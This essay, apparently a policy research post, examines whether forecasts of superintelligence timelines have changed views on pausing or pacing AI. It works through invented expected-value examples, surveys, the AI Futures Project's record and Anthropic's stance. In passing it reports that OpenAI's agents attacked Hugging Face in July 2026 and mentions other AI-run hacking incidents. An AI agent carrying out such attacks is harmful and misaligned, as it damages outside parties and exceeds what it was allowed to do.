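People who disagree about the date can also agree in advance on what would make them act. Karnofsky hoped for this when he promoted responsible scaling policies. IFP likewise hopes that people who expect different amounts of acceleration can all accept its proposed thresholds for automated AI research. Someone who doubts that AI will reach a threshold expects never to have to act on the commitment.

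The value of the bargain depends on how well the trigger works. In the invented example, suppose a pause begins only when a warning sign appears. If superintelligence will arrive by 2030, there is some probability that the sign appears in time. If it won't, there is a 10% chance of a false alarm, which leads to a pause that loses 30 and achieves nothing. The table shows the expected net benefit.

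| Policy | Person at 6% | Person at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Pause immediately | −24 | 20 |
| Trigger that works in time 80% of the time | 0.5 | 26.5 |
| Trigger that works in time 50% of the time | −0.7 | 16 |

With the better trigger, both people prefer to wait for the evidence, though the person at 6% gains very little by doing so. With the worse trigger, the person at 50% should pause immediately, and the person at 6% should neither pause immediately nor wait for the evidence. The person at 50% should wait only if the trigger works in time in more than about 61% of cases.

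The economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo favour an adaptive speed limit, which a regulator would tighten or relax as it learned more. Suppose, for illustration, that the limit was twice the rate of progress before October 2025. People who don't expect an intelligence explosion should think this would do little to slow companies, which would rarely reach the limit. But in the takeoff that *AI 2040* describes, automated researchers make progress 25 times as fast, and the limit would make them take about a year to do what they could otherwise do in a month.

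A regulator would have to measure progress well enough to enforce the limit. Even with access to Anthropic's staff and unreleased models, METR could only narrow the company's speed-up to between 1.3 and 3 times. If the limit had been 2 times, a regulator couldn't have told whether Anthropic was breaking it.

### Setting limits before the danger is clear

Researchers at MIRI draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. They argue that if nobody can predict when AI will become dangerous, nobody can count on a warning sign appearing in time. They would therefore set limits early and low enough to leave a wide safety margin, as Scher and colleagues' draft agreement does for training.

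Some evidence supports their worry. METR took months to judge that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The delay probably did little harm, because METR thought those models posed a low risk, but a similar delay during a fast takeoff could be disastrous.

Uncertainty about the date also makes early limits more burdensome, because on a forecast as wide as Ord's, governments might have to enforce them for decades before AI would have become dangerous without them. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2050, and agreements hold for only a decade or two, limits that began in 2027 could collapse before they were most needed.

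Governments could compromise by keeping a trigger but making it more sensitive. Suppose that, in the invented example, this raised the chance of a timely warning from 50% to 80% and the chance of a false alarm from 10% to 30%. For the person who gives early arrival a 50% chance, the expected benefit would rise from 16 to 23.5, more than they would expect from pausing immediately. For the person who gives it a 6% chance, the expected benefit would fall from −0.7 to −5.1. The two could agree to wait for evidence but still disagree about how much is enough.

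## Whether changed forecasts have changed opinions

Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive have moved by years since 2022, sometimes later and sometimes earlier. If the expected date determines what people want done about AI, those preferences should have changed too. Surveys can test this for large groups, and public statements for a few forecasters, companies and officials.

### Surveys of researchers and the public

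In the 2022 AI Impacts survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers' median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2060. A year later it was 2047, 13 years sooner. Even so, the share of respondents who said society should give AI safety research a higher priority stayed at about 70%. Wanting more safety research is, however, a much weaker position than wanting a pause.

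Respondents to the 2023 survey also chose which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current pace and 38% a faster one. The headline results give dates and preferred pace separately, so they don't show whether the researchers who expected early arrival were the ones who preferred a slower pace.

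A study that compared the two answers could still mislead if it reported only an average, because the same forecast can move people in opposite directions. A near date makes Christiano want a pause, but it made Aschenbrenner want a national project. If hearing an earlier date moved 15% of the sample towards a pause and another 15% towards a race, average support for a pause might not change, even though 30% of the sample had changed their minds.

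An experiment published in 2025 comes closer to testing cause and effect. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed about 2,400 American adults, telling different groups that transformative AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and giving a control group no date. Reading a forecast made people slightly more worried about losing jobs to AI, but barely changed their support for policies such as retraining and a basic income. Menon and Zhang asked about help for workers, not about a pause, and ran the survey before the hacking incidents of 2026. Their result is a modest reason to doubt that publicising an earlier date would by itself increase public support for a slowdown.

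A large majority of American voters already wanted to slow AI development three years before the short forecasts of November 2026, so those forecasts can't have created that majority. In July 2023, YouGov polled about 1,000 voters for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, and found that 72% preferred to slow AI development down and 8% to speed it up. 80,000 Hours (2026) reports that two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast, but doesn't name the pollster. The two questions differ too much to show a trend.

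The Forecasting Research Institute could produce better evidence because it surveys the same panel of experts repeatedly. If it also asked them each time how fast they wanted AI to advance, it could check whether the experts whose dates moved most were the ones who changed their minds about speed.

### What the AI Futures Project recommended as its dates moved

The AI Futures Project has published more forecasts than almost anyone else in this debate, and much policy advice. The table below gives its record since 2025. Because the forecasts are for different milestones, the rows show the direction of change better than its size.

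| When | Forecast | Policy advice |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI is 2028; his co-authors' range from 2031 to 2035 | *AI 2027* has one ending with a race and one with a slowdown, and endorses neither as a plan |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI moves to the end of 2029 | work on Plan A is under way |
| December 2025 | a new model puts full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the old one did | two near-term priorities for the United States |
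| April 2026 | medians for an Automated Coder: Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | none with the forecast |
| July and August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029 | Plan A, then tentative proposals for domestic rules |
| November 2026 | an SAR is likely in 2027 | an industry-wide pause as soon as possible, then an international agreement |

On the day *AI 2027* was released, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and Scott Alexander told readers to treat the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. Kokotajlo then moved his date back by almost two more years. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave a later date for full automation of coding, in significant part because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research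 before then.

The forecast dates began to move earlier again in April. Kokotajlo and colleagues changed Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that the length of coding tasks AI can complete seemed to be growing faster. They had thought it doubled every 5.5 months, and now estimated 4 months (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo had also required an Automated Coder to complete tasks that take a person three years, with an 80% success rate. He cut this to one year because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 impressed him, so part of the change in his date came from his judgement of what an Automated Coder must be able to do.

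Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported by August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that their dates were only slightly shorter but that they felt somewhat more confident in them. In November, after METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland's median for an SAR changed much more, from about 2030 to 2027.

The group's policy advice did not closely follow these changes in its forecasts. When the AI Futures Project released Plan A in July 2026, it said the scenario had taken up most of its time for the past year, so it developed this proposal to delay superintelligence by a decade while its own expected dates were furthest away. Kokotajlo's expected date in July 2026 was close to his date in April 2025, but over that period the group went from recommending no plan to recommending a very ambitious one. The simplest explanation is that it had spent a year thinking about what to recommend.

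Expecting superintelligence sooner changed who Lifland and colleagues think has to act first, but they still want an international agreement. They link to Plan A as the model for it. In Plan A, the stop begins in 2029, after the United States and China reach a deal. In November, the group asked companies to stop before any deal exists, because a deal would take too long.

The AI Futures Project's posts also show this change of emphasis. From May to December 2025, its policy posts covered subjects such as the European Union's code of practice and publishing the instructions that companies give their models. On 10 November 2026, it published both its new forecast and a proposal for checking how companies use their computing power. Eight days later, it published a detailed pacing plan.

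Other people who shortened their dates also changed their methods. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 and concludes that avoiding catastrophe may require aggressive pacing or a pause within 6 to 12 months. He tells campaigners to drop projects that can't produce results by then and to press the companies directly or lobby California. He would have them turn to Washington only after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face. Someone who shared his fears but expected superintelligence in 2040 would have no reason to give up on Congress so quickly.

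A person can also doubt the new date and keep the same policy. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50% and warns that others are overreacting. But he writes on his blog, thezvi, that he has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if someone builds it that year, and concludes, "We need more time." The difference between his estimate and the AI Futures Project's matters little to this view, because both are far above the probability at which he would start to worry.

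### Anthropic changed its position while its date stood still

Anthropic's stance on pausing changed twice while its expected date for powerful AI barely moved. In March 2025 it told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In early 2026 Amodei thought such AI could be one or two years away, about the same date or slightly later.

That February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards fell short. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In September, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. An early expected date for superintelligence therefore accompanied both a weaker commitment to pause and, later, a stronger call to slow down.

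These positions are more consistent than they look, since both fit a company that thinks restraint is worthwhile only if its competitors share it. In February, Anthropic declined to stop alone while rivals caught up. In September, Amodei asked for everyone to slow down together with the government's help, which would avoid that problem. But Anthropic gave up a pledge to pause regardless of what rivals did, which would have demanded far more of the company than an appeal to the industry.

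Something other than the date must have prompted the appeal. The Indian Express presents it as a response to the year's hacking incidents, though Amodei also cited the faster progress since the summer. The newspaper reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the appeal, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it.

### American officials in 2025

In 2025, the Trump administration settled its policy before AI progress seemed to slow. Trump cancelled Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The administration titled its July AI plan *Winning the Race*.

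Officials already had their policy when they began to talk of distant AGI, and later forecasts gave them a new argument for it. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, and Sriram Krishnan and David Sacks, the White House's leading AI advisers, took this as proof that the warnings of imminent AGI had been wrong. In November, when Kokotajlo's later dates attracted attention, Krishnan complained that he had been misled, as Marcus describes in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*.

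Vice President Vance is a more interesting case because, as Axios reported, he had read *AI 2027*, which forecast superintelligence in 2027. In May 2025, Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked him whether the United States might pause. Vance answered that he didn't know, because China might carry on. He did not say that superintelligence was too far away.

Later expected dates for AGI may have had some effect on export policy. Trump decided to allow H200 sales to China in December 2025, when many people thought AGI was further away than they had expected. But Nvidia had long wanted to sell to China, so the timing is only weak evidence that forecasts influenced the decision.

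By 9 July 2026, Axios was describing the administration as having only just come around to the idea of AI safety. That was two days before the attack on Hugging Face began and four months before the AI Futures Project forecast an SAR in 2027.

### Fear, money and incidents

Fear of superintelligence may lead people to believe it is near, rather than the other way around. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disagreements about AI's future rest less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history and technological change. It quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". The study analyzes arguments and does not measure anyone's fears or forecasts.

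The AI Futures Project's record counts against the simplest version of this idea. If fear had set Kokotajlo's date, the date should have stayed close, but in 2025 he postponed it by almost two years while still warning of catastrophe. Fear could instead make people accept alarming evidence more readily than reassuring evidence. Karthik Tadepalli's change of mind shows how this might look. He first endorsed METR's findings, then grew uncomfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that METR's study concerns only the automation of AI research. People with late dates mostly doubt the next step, from automated research to AI that beats experts at everything, and METR offered no evidence about it. If he is right, those people had little reason in November to change their dates for superintelligence.

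Opinions within the AI safety community are also less independent than the number of alarmed people suggests. Mother Jones calls the community a small world, and notes that some formerly sceptical observers now partly agree with it. Many of these people reacted to the same study within days of each other, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had each studied a different company.

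Commercial interest could shape both forecasts and policies. Marcus called *AI 2027* "practically marketing materials" for companies that want investors to believe AGI is imminent. The AI Futures Project isn't raising money for an AI company, but it depends on numbers from AI companies. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave a little weight to company researchers who kept predicting that automated AI research was near. One method behind the November forecast extended a graph of Anthropic's automation levels, and another extended the productivity gains that its employees reported.

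Lifland and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring on this point. Employees' reports of their own productivity are probably the easiest of these figures to inflate, yet extending them gave the latest SAR date of any of the group's simple methods, mid-2028. Extending Anthropic's automation levels gave late 2027, and a method based on the quality of AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. This last method relies on an estimate by METR, an outside group, though METR used data that Anthropic supplied.

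Anthropic also has conflicting interests, so neither its forecasts nor its denials are neutral evidence. ETV Bharat notes that it was preparing to sell shares while METR was at work, and investors like fast progress. But 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the company planned to have much stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time it reached its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold. Saying they had might have excited investors, but denying it would have helped the company avoid those costly duties.

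The incidents of 2026 explain the timing of the change in opinion better than the forecasts do. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in mid-July, more than a thousand AI company employees signed the pacing letter on 28 July, and Amodei published his appeal in September. The largest change in the forecasts came two months after that. If expected dates had been the main influence, most of the change in opinion should have followed METR's report.

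A warning without a date can also move a leader. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war but gave no year. Fisher and Severini recount that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, responded in less than two weeks with proposals for global governance of AI.

However, the same progress produced both the incidents and the earlier expected dates, because models that can run a hacking campaign for days are also better at AI research. The pacing letter was about automated AI research rather than hacking, and its signatories could see that research speeding up inside their own companies. They may have shortened their private forecasts months before METR published anything. The order of events is good evidence that the November forecasts didn't start the movement for pacing, but weaker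 evidence that expected dates played no part in it.

### Whether short forecasts feed the race

Marcus makes the more serious charge that short forecasts helped build American policy around a race that needn't happen. Fisher and Severini give the reasoning behind it. People who believe that transformative AI is certain to come and that the first to build it will gain an enormous advantage will hurry to be first, and their investment makes the forecast more likely to come true. When the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman AI in 1993, he argued that people would stop at nothing to build it first.

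In this argument, the case against restraint rests mostly on the belief that transformative AI is inevitable. Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think it is certain from those who think it is merely likely. Someone who is certain that a rival will succeed by 2028 gains little from restraint, but someone who thinks 2028 is likely *unless governments act* has good reason to try it. The AI Futures Project attaches that condition to its forecasts, but readers can forget it, because a year in a headline is easier to remember than a clause about deliberate slowdowns.

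Prominent forecasts moved later in the winter of 2025–26, which should have slowed the race if short forecasts were its main cause. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quoted Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk, who said many people had pushed their dates back over the past year. Yet Kokotajlo and colleagues report that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue in early February, nine months after its release. Companies with that much demand for their products would compete hard even if nobody had ever mentioned superintelligence. Forecasts may matter more to investors, who are paying for data centres years ahead of the revenue.

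### What a missed forecast costs

The other charge is that forecasters who raise false alarms will make the public stop listening. Marcus declared in November 2025 that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was". Lifland and colleagues estimate that, a year later, AI was speeding up research by an amount that *AI 2027* had not expected for another five months, so on that measure the forecast looked too cautious.

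In thezvi's *AI #194*, Mowshowitz responds in advance to people who will call the forecasters discredited if 2027 passes uneventfully. He says the forecasters should lose some credibility, about as much as Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016. Silver gave Trump a real chance when others put Clinton at 99%, so a Clinton win would have counted only slightly against him. Even when a forecaster's probabilities are sound, events will arrive later than the median forecast half the time.

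An example shows how much trust a forecaster should lose after a missed forecast. Suppose someone thinks a forecaster and a sceptic are equally likely to understand AI better. The forecaster gives top-expert-level AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, the middle of Lifland and colleagues' range, and the sceptic gives it 5%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the probability that the forecaster understands AI better should fall from 50% to 0.50/(0.50 + 0.95), or about 34%. If it does arrive, that probability should rise to about 91%. If the forecaster had instead said 90%, a miss should lower the probability to under 10%.

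The defence therefore works only for people who state a probability and keep to it in public. Campaigners and headline writers often don't, and the AI Futures Project made its position harder to defend by naming a scenario after a year that was already earlier than its lead author's median forecast. Kokotajlo's longer record helps him. His 2021 essay about the following five years got most things right, according to Astral Codex Ten, and some of its errors were in predicting progress later than it came. For example, he expected AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and it did so in late 2022.

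Anthropic's prediction will be tested sooner and leaves less room for error. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before METR's study, expected that events would clearly falsify the prediction by the middle of 2027. It also noted that some of Anthropic's statements, such as "we expect", sound like a probability above 50%, while others sound weaker. Without a stated probability, readers can't work out how much less to trust Anthropic if the prediction is wrong.
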